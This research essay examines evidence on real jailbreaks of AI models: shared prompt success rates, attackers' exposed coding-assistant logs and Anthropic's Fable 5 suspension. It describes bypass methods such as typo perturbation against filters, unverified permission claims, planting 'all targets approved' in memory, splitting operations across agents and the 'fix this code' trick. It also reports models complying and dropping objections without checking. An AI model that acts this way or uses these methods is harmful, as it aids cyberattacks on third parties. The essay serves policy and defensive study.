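Many of the shared prompts worked on a wide range of questions. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on 390 questions, and 37 of the prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. These rates overstate the prompts' effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, many of them requests for things like legal or financial advice. On questions about illegal activity, the average prompt raised the success rate from 5% to 52%.

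The prompts' average success rate fell from 67% on the June version of GPT-3.5 to 10% on the November version. The November model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included an old jailbreak prompt, so OpenAI had probably added a filter that recognised the prompts themselves. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 48% to 86%, so a simple script could do much of the adapting needed to evade the filter. To protect their prompts, some Discord users asked others not to post them publicly.

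A collection of shared prompts is weak evidence of misuse, because it doesn't show who used the prompts or what those users asked. It also leaves out prompts that people kept to themselves.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Logs of real conversations come closer to showing what attackers do. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of such logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online and had mostly used closed models.

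Usually the user claimed to have permission for the work, for example because they owned the server or were taking part in a bug bounty, and the model complied without checking. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

Claims of permission work well in computer security because an authorised tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. The attacker doesn't disguise the request, but only claims to have the permission that would make it legitimate. This would probably be much less useful to someone asking for help with a chemical weapon, since hardly any claim of permission would make that request acceptable. The finding may therefore not extend beyond cyberattacks.

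A few attackers did look for a reusable method. A fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, stated in the assistant's long-term memory that all targets were approved, so that the statement would apply to every later session. This is the clearest sign in the logs of an attacker seeking universality. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated intrusions, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents so that no single request looked like an attack. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

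Other users got around refusals by changing models. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a lot of time trying to get one model to look for flaws in Telegram apps, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the attacker's agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. An attacker who can switch to an uncensored model has no need for an adaptable jailbreak.

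Cisco Talos concludes that the models' safeguards accomplished little, but models objected or refused at some point in about half of the ten or so cases it describes at length. One user with little programming knowledge was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model wrote a basic version, then began to resist as it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then the tool existed, but the user had to argue with the model over every later repair. In another case, a model described a mass email campaign as close to phishing, then dropped its objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers.

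It is hard to tell how typical these cases are. The analysis doesn't give the total number of logs or the share of requests that models refused, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a percentage. The email case is based on five sessions and another case on 64. In a case involving stolen passwords and keys, the researchers recovered no conversation, so it provides no evidence about jailbreaks. Some of the users may also have been security testers who had the permission they claimed.

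The sample also includes only people who carelessly exposed their own files. Skilled attackers who delete their logs are missing, and they may well use better jailbreaks. The logs also contain little information about cost. One novice bug hunter kept telling the assistant to use as few tokens as possible, which suggests some concern about the bill, but the analysis does not separate the cost of getting past refusals from the cost of the work itself.

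Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* examines data from the infrastructure of a more persistent group of attackers, who broke into systems linked to the Mexican government and took about 150 gigabytes of data. They tried to jailbreak Claude and repeatedly revised their prompts, apparently because simply claiming to have permission did not get them everything they wanted. PAIR automates this kind of trial and error.

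### What developers see and what they publish

Developers have fuller records than outside investigators because all conversations on their services pass through their systems. Anthropic requires that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It has also promised to show the US government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.

Even these records miss the most successful attacks, because a company can ban only the users it notices, and an undetected jailbreak looks like ordinary use. The company also cannot see what a banned user does next with an uncensored model on their own computer.

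Much of what companies learn also stays private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that the bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks bind researchers to secrecy, even about jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Companies grade the reports themselves and have a reason to understate their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for published figures on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long repairs take. As head of FAR.AI, Gleave has a professional interest in more outside testing, but such figures would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

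Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If xAI did nothing, attackers could keep reusing the jailbreak, as they could with the old one for DeepSeek.

The essay also repeats a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. A group that teaches jailbreaking presumably wants techniques that work for many people and questions. But the essay doesn't describe the techniques or say how often they succeed, so the report is weak evidence of which properties the group looks for.

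### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak with the largest known consequences in 2026 was narrow, and no criminal is publicly known to have used it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and the treasury secretary on 11 June.

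The government acted the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

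The technique needed no special skill. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, described it in a blog post. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, which required finding the flaws first. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

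The two sides disagreed about whether this mattered. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help, and about 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the company's response. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order, since Nolan (2026) notes that media reports also mentioned concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

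The public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrow technical point, although much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests and from an expert it had approached. The government has not published a case that the technique gave attackers something new. Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem was less accurate, because Anthropic's new classifier soon blocked the technique almost every time. She also warned that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the classifier does flag more harmless coding requests.

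The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

There were also claims of broader jailbreaks. According to Aixploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5*, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a successful bypass shortly after the launch. The claim is unconfirmed, and at the end of June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. The evidence is better for a universal jailbreak of a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one got the model to help with cyberattacks, although none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks had been universal on it.

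### How the severity scale weighs breadth against harm

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious a narrow jailbreak can be, and there was no agreed way to settle it. Anthropic responded by drafting a rating scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to develop. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

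Capability gain matters most of the four scores that make up the rating. If a jailbreak takes attackers no further than their existing tools, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, even if it works on every request. A narrow jailbreak can still earn a high rating, because a zero for breadth doesn't stop the scoring.

Universality therefore counts for less than it does in *AutoBreach*. The score for ease of weaponisation partly reflects efficiency, because it is lower if a technique needs many retries. Adaptability is not scored separately, but reviewers can raise the rating if the developer cannot quickly block the jailbreak.

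The rating of Amazon's technique depends heavily on the comparison with existing tools. The technique was easy to use and find, which would normally raise its rating. But if weaker public models can do the same work, as Anthropic found, the capability gain is zero and the technique gets CJS-0. If reviewers had seen even a small gain, the other scores would have counted and the rating could have been higher.

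The developer therefore strongly influences the result if it also chooses and runs the comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want an independent body to grade reports. CNAS (2026), a think tank, recommends that the US government set up its own process to collect jailbreak reports, assess the severity of the jailbreaks and decide how strongly to respond.
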